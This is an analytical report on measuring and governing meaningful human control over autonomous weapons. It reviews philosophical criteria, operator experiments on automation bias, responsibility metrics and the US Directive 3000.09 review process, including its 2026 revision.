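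Finally, public approval does not make a weapon morally acceptable. A majority of Americans supported building these weapons once they imagined a rival doing it first, but a rival's programme does not make the munition any safer for the people beside the radar. The best way to address this is to ask people for their reasons as well as whether they approve. When Carpenter did so, the vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own forces, not civilians, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. An assessor can check whether such reasons apply to the weapon in question. A government could also treat strong public opposition as a reason to hold back without treating strong support as permission.

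## Measuring how much of the decision the human still makes

The radar-hunting munition posed a low risk near a town if an operator could abort its attack, but a high risk if the evidence that the operator would do so in time was weak. To get better evidence, a design team has to measure what operators actually contribute. Researchers have tried questionnaires, reaction times, information theory and weighted scores, but these methods can give contradictory results for the same operator.

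### Tracking and tracing

Human control has to be defined before it can be measured. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, share Roff's view that a person who presses a button without understanding the situation is not in control. They add that even people who help cause the outcome may lack control if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or do not understand what the system can do.

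The two philosophers then adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons. They arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
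- Tracing: people can trace whatever the system does back to at least one human being in the chain of design and operation.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a thermometer to explain tracking. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity does. If an ambulance parks next to the enemy radar, the commander has a reason to hold fire, and the munition is under control in this respect only if the attack then stops. Either the software or an operator with a video link could stop it, because the condition applies to people and machine together.

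Their version of tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it, so a general who signs for a weapon without understanding it would not satisfy the condition.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A weapon could satisfy both with nobody watching if its designers had foreseen the ambulance. Remote control doesn't guarantee that either is met, since the operator might approve every target that appears on the screen. Anyone who agrees with Asaro that a human must decide every use of force will find this too permissive. It is also unclear whose reasons count when the commander wants the radar destroyed and the legal adviser wants the flats next door spared.

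### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. Their own examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants. The last column of the table below applies the properties to the munition.

| Property | What it requires | What a team could check for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | People specify where the system can work and where it ought to, and build in limits that keep it there | Who decided how close to a town is too close, and does the munition stay outside that line? |
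| Compatible representations | People and machine work from matching information about the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | Does the operator know that the airport's radar resembles the enemy's? |
| Ability and authority | People are able to change what the system does, and have permission to | Can the operator recognise a wrong target and abort before it is too late? |
| Links to responsible people | People who make morally important decisions know that they are responsible, and others can find those decisions afterwards | Do the records connect a strike with whoever loaded the signal library and whoever ordered the launch? |

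The rule for the third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Suppose the munition's operator has full authority to abort, but the video shows the target clearly only three seconds before impact, and the operator needs eight seconds to recognise it. The operator has the authority to abort but not the ability, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a wrong strike. The team can fix the mismatch by providing a better camera or an earlier decision point. Otherwise, the responsibility belongs to whoever approved the launch.

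The first property is the hardest to verify. Engineers can enforce a geographical boundary, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree and many of the relevant considerations have no numerical measure. They therefore say that checking the moral boundaries requires deliberation in context rather than a yes-or-no test. They set no minimum for any of the properties.

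### Drivers who react late and feel in control

The properties define what to look for but not how to measure it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from the university, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. The software kept the speed at 50 km/h and helped to steer. In every automated run, it also steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

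Each driver completed four runs in each of two modes. In shared control, driver and software both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In traded control, the software gave way as soon as the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take over again one second after the driver stopped pushing. After each run, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, such as that they had enough control, that the car had understood their intentions, or that they had felt responsible. The researchers compared these ratings with reaction times, steering forces, the number of takeovers and other behaviour.

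Shared control produced faster reactions (by 1.33 standard deviations), gentler steering, more interventions and more time before a collision. These were four of the eight differences the team had predicted.

The link between behaviour and feeling was much weaker. The experiment confirmed only one of fifteen predicted relationships. The more the driver and the software pulled the wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. A second relationship was statistically significant but the opposite of what was predicted, since drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. They had also considered complacency, but that explanation fits the results poorly because shared control had both quicker reactions and higher ratings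 for control.

With fifteen tests and 24 people, one odd result could be due to chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, which the result on opposing forces meets (0.001) but the result on late reactions does not (0.014). Still, the study does not support using operators' confidence as a substitute for watching what they do. The feeling of being understood was also an illusion, because the software followed a fixed path and could not adapt to anyone.

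Drivers in both modes gave high ratings for feeling responsible, apparently because the researchers had told them that they were. Soldiers would probably also say they feel responsible. An assessor can take this as evidence that they know their duty, but not that they can carry it out.

### Adapting the method to weapons

The experiment left out the first property because both modes had the same operating domain. A weapon trial would have to test it by including situations in which the weapon approaches or crosses a moral boundary, such as a school bus stopping beside the target, and recording whether anybody notices.

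The error would also have to be harder to see. A driver can see the motorcyclist through the windscreen, but a weapon's operator may have only the picture from the sensor that misled the software. A useful trial would compare crews with and without a second, independent source of information.

Steering away from the motorcyclist was always correct, but aborting an attack is not always correct. If the trial contained only wrong targets, an operator who aborted every attack would get a perfect result. The trial so also needs genuine targets, including cases in which the machine is right and the operator's first impression is wrong. George and colleagues suggest future research on situations in which the automation outperforms the human. Their drivers also spent only about fourteen minutes on the main runs and met a failure in every automated run, so the study can't show how people behave after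 weeks without a failure.

Finally, the team measured only the driver's control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, makes a similar criticism of one framework for autonomous weapons, which concentrates on the operator although many other people influence the weapon. He describes an earlier scoring method for automated driving that rates how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. For the munition, these people would include the engineer who chose the sensor, the analyst who compiled the signal library and the officer who drew the search area.

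In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO propose three measures for military teams that also cover such earlier decisions. The measures are how much control people feel they have, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well, and whether they afterwards consider the team's decisions ethical. The second seems the most useful for a weapon, since it can expose an impossible task even if the crew is satisfied. The third relies on the crew's own moral judgement, so it works only if that judgement is sound.

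Eight soldiers tried an early version in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through a town where a block of flats had exploded. An unarmed, dog-shaped robot helped them search. Several said control mattered, but they did not want it to involve approving many of the robot's actions. They also said they felt less in control when they could not tell what the robot was doing out of sight. The TNO team concluded that more of the control should come from instructions given before the mission. This reduces the workload and leaves more time for moral reflection, but people decide with less information about the situation.

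### The human share in an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach the problem without asking operators anything. They start with a simple question: if an observer knows everything the machine has sensed, calculated and recommended, how uncertain is the observer still about what will happen? In their model, only the human can account for the remaining uncertainty. The human's share is

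Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y_1, …, Y_m, Y_a, Y_s) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and machine finally carry out. Y_1 to Y_m are the machine's measurements, Y_a is its analysis of them, and Y_s is the action it selects. H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of 0. The vertical bar means "once we know". For a weapon whose operator has the last word, the formula becomes

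Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where Y is the machine's label, "target" or "not a target", and X is the operator's choice to attack or abort. The result lies between 0, if the machine's label completely determines the attack, and 1, if the label makes no difference to it.

Douer and Meyer then calculate the human share for an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is and combines its label sensibly with independent information. They measure the skill of both operator and machine as the distance, in standard deviations, between typical readings for targets and for harmless objects. In their example, a fifth of all objects are targets. The human share is below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator, and close to zero if it is three times as good. If both are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when they are very capable and 60 to 80 per cent when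 they are not.

An ideal operator contributes little to the decision when the weapon recognizes targets far better than he or she does, even if a rule requires the operator's approval. Douer and Meyer call simple demands to keep a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". They warn that such an operator may become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system that he or she hardly influenced.

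The operator's share can rise if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. In one calculation, the machine is three times as good as the operator, and the operator's share is below 10 per cent. The share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if the evidence the operator requires before attacking is more than ten times stronger or weaker than the machine requires. An operator who is far more or far less worried about killing civilians than the designers were would have this effect.

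The model ignores time, so a person who must approve each attack can have the same share of the decision as one who can only veto it. In reality, someone who is distracted for ten seconds prevents an attack if their approval is required, but permits it if they only have a veto. The model also assumes that human and machine behaviour stays the same over time, which would not hold with a new crew or software that learns.

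The share is an average over many possible attacks, so it is of little use for judging who caused a particular one. Douer and Meyer mention another measure for single events, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would have made a person's choice decisive. Suppose three officers vote on an attack, two approvals are enough, and all three approve. Each vote would have been decisive if one of the others had been different, so N is 1 and each officer's responsibility is one half. This measure is of limited use to designers because it requires the actions and outcome to be known, but an investigator might use it.

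### Influence without good judgement

The share also does not show whether the operator improves anything. Suppose half of all objects are targets, and the machine labels 90 per cent of objects correctly, with errors equally common in both directions. An operator pays no attention to the objects and reverses 5 per cent of the labels at random. Attacks and aborts are still evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

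H(X | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29, although all that he or she has added is mistakes. The same calculation for other operators gives these results:

| What the operator does | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses 5% of labels at random | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reverses 10% of labels at random | 0.47 | 82% |
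| Reverses exactly the 10% that are wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Reverses half of the labels at random | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses every label | 0 | 10% |

An operator who catches every error gets the same score as one who reverses one label in ten without looking. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the maximum score, and one who always reverses the label gets zero, because the label still determines the outcome.

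Random operators violate the assumptions of Douer and Meyer's weapon example, but the general formula still applies to them, and a tired crew may behave more like random operators than ideal ones. Douer and Meyer claim only that meaningful control requires some causal influence, which is compatible with these results. A low human share is a reason to look more closely, because it may mean either that the operator approves everything blindly or that a careful operator has checked a very good machine and agreed with it.

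A minimum share would be a bad requirement for a ministry to set. For an ideal operator, the share falls as the machine improves, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement by supplying worse software. It would be better to report the share with a second number, the proportion of wrong labels the operator reverses minus the proportion of correct labels the operator reverses. This difference is 1 for the operator who reverses every wrong label and no correct ones, and 0 for every other operator in the table.

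### Adding up five scores

Nayak and colleagues took a different approach in the paper that rated eleven cyber operations and one imaginary, well-governed system. They score how well the state that deploys a weapon understands it (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit its decisions afterwards (A). Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the total is

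0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Each score has written reference points. For override, 0 means there is no way to abort, 0.5 means aborting requires a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 means a designated operator can abort at any time. For time, 0 means an action becomes visible only once it is irreversible, and 1 means it becomes visible hours or more before that. A team can do much of this scoring before the first trial. This is an advantage over the human share, which requires data or assumptions about how people behave.

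The weights, however, are illustrative. Override has the largest weight, 0.30, because the European Union's AI Act and ICRC guidance emphasise the ability to stop a system, but nobody has derived that figure from evidence. The paper describes how a panel of 8 to 15 experts could set the weights, but no such panel has met yet.

A weapon can also pass on its total score despite a weakness that should disqualify it. Nayak and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.875 for one mix of targets. A weapon that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on everything else reaches 0.88 and passes, although they would require about 0.93 for override alone. Similarly, because time has a low weight, a weapon that gives people no time to intervene but is otherwise perfect scores 0.90. They acknowledge the problem and also require every score to pass separately. A ministry that does this hardly needs the total, except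 perhaps to rank weapons that have already passed.

To test whether the reference points are clear enough, Nayak and colleagues had three instances of a large language model score all twelve cases. The three agreed closely with each other, but they gave the imaginary system 0.80 to 0.82, which is below the pass mark. It had passed with 0.91 in the original scoring. Three instances of one model may misread the reference points in the same way, so human raters could well disagree more.

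The two methods can give opposite results for the same operator. Suppose an operator has a working abort button but never presses it. The weighted method gives full marks for override, while Douer and Meyer's formula gives a human share of zero. An operator who presses the button at random gets the same override score and a higher human share. A team has to run experiments to find out whether people press the button at the right moments.

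### People who follow random advice

Accounts of the Patriot missile's friendly-fire deaths in 2003 cite overtrust, but in a laboratory researchers can control the quality of the machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people responded to worthless advice from a robot. They reminded participants in a simulated drone mission that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight grey images, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot then gave its advice, and participants decided again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

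The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random. It contradicted the participants in half of the twelve rounds, whether or not they were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
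| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9 per cent of contested answers when the robot was a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent when it was a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Participants' own uncertainty seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept them.

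Calling this overtrust is a little harsh on the participants, because they never learned whether an answer was right. If they believed that the robot was right nine times out of ten, changing their minds was reasonable. Their only clue that it was guessing was how often it disagreed with them. A robot with 90 per cent accuracy would have contradicted a person with 72 per cent accuracy in about four of twelve rounds, while this one did so in six, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment is better evidence that people defer to a machine whose accuracy they don't know than that they ignore signs of poor accuracy. Soldiers will sometimes be in the same position, because after many attacks nobody establishes who was killed.

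Douer and Meyer's formula gives surprisingly reassuring results for these experiments. In the first, the final answer matched the robot's in about 79 per cent of rounds. If final answers were evenly split between enemies and civilians, and people followed the robot equally often whichever answer it gave, the human share of the decision was about 0.75 in the first experiment and 0.67 in the second. An assessor who saw only these numbers might conclude that people had kept most of the decision, without learning that the robot's answers were randomly generated.

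Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. The first remedy may be weak by itself. Their participants had unlimited time to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, yet they still reversed most of the answers that differed from it. However, they could consult only a fading memory. An operator who can look again through a second camera has better reason to keep their original answer.

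### From the public to the officer cadets

The largest experiment on this subject is also about identifying military targets. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and urban areas of China and Russia. Participants made a first identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design lets researchers distinguish automation bias from its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

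People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to follow it too readily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on algorithms.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with future officers. A course director at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were similar in age and education. They had reason to expect either more or less automation bias among the cadets, because officers under time pressure might rely more on a machine, but West Point teaches cadets about AI and its responsible use. The cadets were less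 prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

This is some of the most relevant evidence available, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn had published their first results by June 2023, so the public answered at least about two years before the cadets did. In between, chatbots became part of everyday life, and many people saw one give a wrong answer in a confident tone. The cadets also chose to take part for a small amount of course credit, and they may have differed from the public before they entered the academy. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

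Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training operators only to distrust the machine would make such errors more likely.

People's written comments about machines are a poor guide to either bias. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice in military ethical dilemmas, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often denied that the robot had any moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one in the robot group reported following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people can find reasons for a choice after a machine has suggested it. The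 study also tested only moral advice, and people who reject a computer's moral judgment may still trust it to identify targets.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Their participants had no training, no rules of engagement, no colleagues to consult and no second sensor, and no lives were at stake. A risk assessment therefore can't use a figure such as 58 or 67 per cent as the rate at which soldiers would give in. West Point cadets are more like the soldiers who would make these decisions, but a twelve-minute survey is not much closer to the conditions those soldiers would face.

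The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to war than its size. People deferred more when they were less sure, which is a general tendency not specific to drones, and uncertainty is common in war. Training and legal duty probably reduce deference, while fatigue, time pressure and a commander who wants results could increase it. Nobody can work out the net effect from civilian experiments, so a ministry would have to test its own crews with the actual equipment.

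The most direct test is to plant errors. Crews work through realistic missions in which the software occasionally labels a bus or the airport's radar as a target, and the team records how many of these errors the crews stop in time and how many genuine targets they reject. In the munition example, the operator reduced the likelihood of a wrong strike from 0.25 to 0.10, which assumes that the operator stops six in ten. Testing this takes a manageable number of planted errors. If a crew stops 27 of 30, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate under those conditions is at least 76 per cent.

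The errors must be rare, however, so the trial takes a long time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A trial with an error every few minutes would keep the crew unusually alert. If one label in every hundred is wrong, a trial with 30 errors requires 3,000 decisions, or 50 hours at one decision a minute. The team would also have to repeat the trial after the weapon enters service, because a crew that caught 27 errors in its first week may catch fewer after six months with a machine that is nearly always right.

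## The United States: senior review under Directive 3000.09

Once a team has measured how often a crew stops a weapon's mistakes, someone has to decide whether the result is good enough. The French guideline does not specify who. In the United States, a Pentagon policy called Directive 3000.09 has assigned this decision to named senior officials since 2012. They review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and a weapon cannot proceed if they refuse approval at either review.

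The first version confused the people who had to apply it. According to the legal publication Lawfare, some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who conducted several of the survey experiments on these weapons, worked on the revision as a Pentagon official. The January 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flow chart and an advisory working group. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz said that it still prohibits no particular weapon. The Arms Control Association, a US research group, found the central standard unchanged and suspected that the Pentagon wanted to make deployment easier.

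### Which weapons need the review

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's reissued directive, defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the department intends it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples is autonomous because it attacks any signal in its library.

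Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review, although they still go through ordinary procurement and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again by targeting only equipment;
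- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it.

The second exemption covers the Phalanx gun and presumably the Patriot missile system, which shot down allied aircraft in 2003. A crewed aircraft probably counts as equipment, so the exemption could apply to targets with people inside.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber systems. The French committee, by contrast, included cyber weapons with lethal effects.

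Classification depends on what the Pentagon intends a weapon to do, which may be less than its software can do. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) reports that some weapons in service are classified as semi-autonomous although they can act autonomously. Commanders may not use such a weapon in an autonomous mode without approval, but this rule relies on their discipline. Officials have to document why a weapon needs no senior review. The working group gives its opinion only if the service developing the weapon asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a review is necessary.

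### Judgement instead of control

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials deliberately avoid the word "control". In a working paper for the UN talks in 2018, the United States argued that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends may control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement. It added that a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon that nobody steers afterwards. The word "appropriate" leaves the level of judgement open because it varies with the weapon and the situation, though this flexibility also suits the US government because it opposes a binding treaty.

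This disagreement is partly about words, since Roff would say that the reflexive operator has no meaningful control either. The substantial difference is that people who demand control usually want someone to be able to stop the weapon after launch, whereas a commander's judgement can end at launch.

Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that select and attack targets with no operator involved after activation, so it does not require a human in the loop. In June 2026, however, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

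### The radar-hunting munition at both gates

Suppose the US Army wants to use the munition in empty desert. The first senior review takes place before formal development, which usually begins after the technology is mature. The Army can therefore pay for years of research without senior review, whereas the French guideline also covers research.

Three officials must approve the project: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the approval before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The working group that supports these officials includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners, all of whom work for the government.

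The officials have seven criteria at each gate. Applied to the munition, they come to roughly this:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A design that lets the commander judge the attack when planning and launching it | A demonstration that commanders and operators can do so with the finished munition |
| Time and area | A design that keeps the attack within the intended limits, and otherwise breaks it off or asks an operator | No separate criterion, though the general policy requires tests to cover it |
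| Risk to others | Target-selection logic and a plan of use that take account of civilian radars and nearby people | No separate criterion; test results and legal review have to cover it |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The results, and proof that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour |
| Operator interface | No separate criterion | A display that trained operators understand, with the munition's status and clear steps for activating and deactivating it |
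| Training | No separate criterion | Courses and procedures that crews use and the Army periodically reviews |
| Failures and tampering | A design that makes them unlikely and limits the damage | Working safeguards, and monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way crews use the munition |
| AI principles | Plans to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

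At the first gate, the Army has to show that the munition will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, and has no radio link to an operator, it must break off the attack by itself, perhaps by flying to an agreed spot and disarming. But the Pentagon sets no maximum time or area. A munition that searches 5,000 square kilometres for two hours can meet this criterion, and so can one that searches 50 square kilometres for ten minutes, as long as each stops where and when its commander intended. The commander knows far less about who is in the larger area, but an official worried about this would have to object on the grounds of human judgement.

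The second review requires test results. Testers must try the munition against an enemy who adapts, for example by switching off its radars or putting a cheap transmitter that imitates one on the roof of a school. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour. The Pentagon's definition of failure is usefully broad. It includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machine, as well as jamming, decoys and software faults. If a crew trusts a wrong label, the Army therefore cannot blame the crew and report that the munition worked.

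A trial with planted errors would be good evidence that operators can exercise judgement. But the Pentagon does not prescribe how to measure this, so the Army could also submit a questionnaire in which operators report that they felt in charge. The driving experiment at Delft suggests that officials should not accept such a questionnaire, because drivers' feeling of control had little relation to how they behaved.

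It is also unclear whether anyone must be able to abort an attack. The Pentagon requires clear procedures for deactivating functions, and one of its five AI principles, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The Army might argue that an automatic shutdown is enough for a munition without a radio link. That would stop a mistaken attack if the munition could detect its error, but not if its software had classified a civilian radar as an enemy's with high confidence.

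Finally, the officials have to decide how much risk is too much, with no more guidance than their French counterparts. The directive requires the services to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and gives no figure. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is supposed to oversee research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so officials evidently knew in 2023 that they lacked such thresholds.

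### Changes and waivers

Suppose the munition passes, and two years later a commander wants to use it near a town. Its intended surroundings now differ substantially from those the officials approved, so it needs a new review, starting at the first gate. Substantial changes in its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures also require a new review. This requirement is one of the best features of the procedure, because moving the same munition from an empty area to a town raised its risk from negligible to high in the risk matrix. Small changes are harder to deal with. If the Army adds one radar to the signal library every month, each update may look insignificant even though the target profile is much wider after three years.

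The Army may need the munition before a second round of tests can be completed. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver provision sets no expiry date and does not require a review afterwards. A waiver covers only the senior approvals and their criteria, so the Army would still have to test the munition, obtain a legal review and comply with the standard of human judgement. But it would remove the check by officials outside the Army at a time when the Army has the strongest reason to be optimistic about its own tests.

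### What the officials need not ask

The American procedure is better than the French guideline at assessing human control. It specifies who decides, lists the evidence they consider, and blocks the weapon if they refuse approval. It does much less to assess acceptability.

None of the fourteen criteria concerns whether a machine ought to decide to kill. If the Army submitted the drone that searches a town for armed fighters, the officials would ask for the same kinds of evidence as for the munition. The drone would probably fail today, because it would have to recognise people who are surrendering. A perfect version could pass, but anyone who agrees with Asaro about the authority to kill would think it should not. Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical concerns.

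The closest thing to a moral line is in the exemptions, which never cover an autonomous weapon that targets people. The senior officials must review any such weapon unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver. They may refuse approval for reasons not on the list, and the working group helps them consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". Moral objections could come up there, perhaps as a concern about how allies would react. It is also reasonable to argue that elected politicians should settle the moral question for all weapons at once, but Congress has not yet done so.

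Outsiders know very little about the results. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. The services may have proposed no weapon that needed a review, they may have categorized their weapons to avoid one, or the reviews may be secret. Each explanation would lead to a different judgment of how well the procedure works.

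There is some evidence about one of the criteria, a weapon's consistency with the AI principles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which said that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target-recognition systems. Senior officials are supposed to check for this consistency at both gates, but weapons that never reach senior review do not get this check.

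Decision-support software is another large omission. During the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A person formally decides on such strikes, so software that helps find targets does not make the weapon autonomous and is not itself a weapon under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating a software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Senior officials would then have to review the software's data and recommendations as well as the missile.

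### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The 2023 text, the latest public version, probably still applies, though officials may be working from an internal draft. Some of the new rules may stay secret, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also announced a classified annex.

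The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up deployment. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. It argues that rivals are already using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can make operations more precise and spare civilians. The memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. "Controllability" here means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This sounds closer to human control than the directive's "judgment", but an agency might satisfy it by correcting the software after a wrong strike.

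Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that a hasty revision would compress testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally closes its bases to American forces, a danger the directive's critics rarely mention. He asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. NOTUS reported the following week that he had not received an answer.

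Horowitz is less worried about the revision, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would like Congress to legislate the human role in decisions about force. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. The reports would be more valuable than the prohibition, since the draft does not say what appropriate judgement involves. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

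Yearly reviews have advantages for a technology that changes so quickly, but they would also make it easier to loosen the criteria gradually. The French committee feared a similar gradual change, in which faster responses would push people out of decisions. Congress would notice the loosening only if it could compare successive versions of the criteria, including the classified parts.

### New offices and the same reviewers

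Hegseth has meanwhile reorganised the people who buy and use these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in the summer he created the post of "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

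The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. The planners want to discuss new acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

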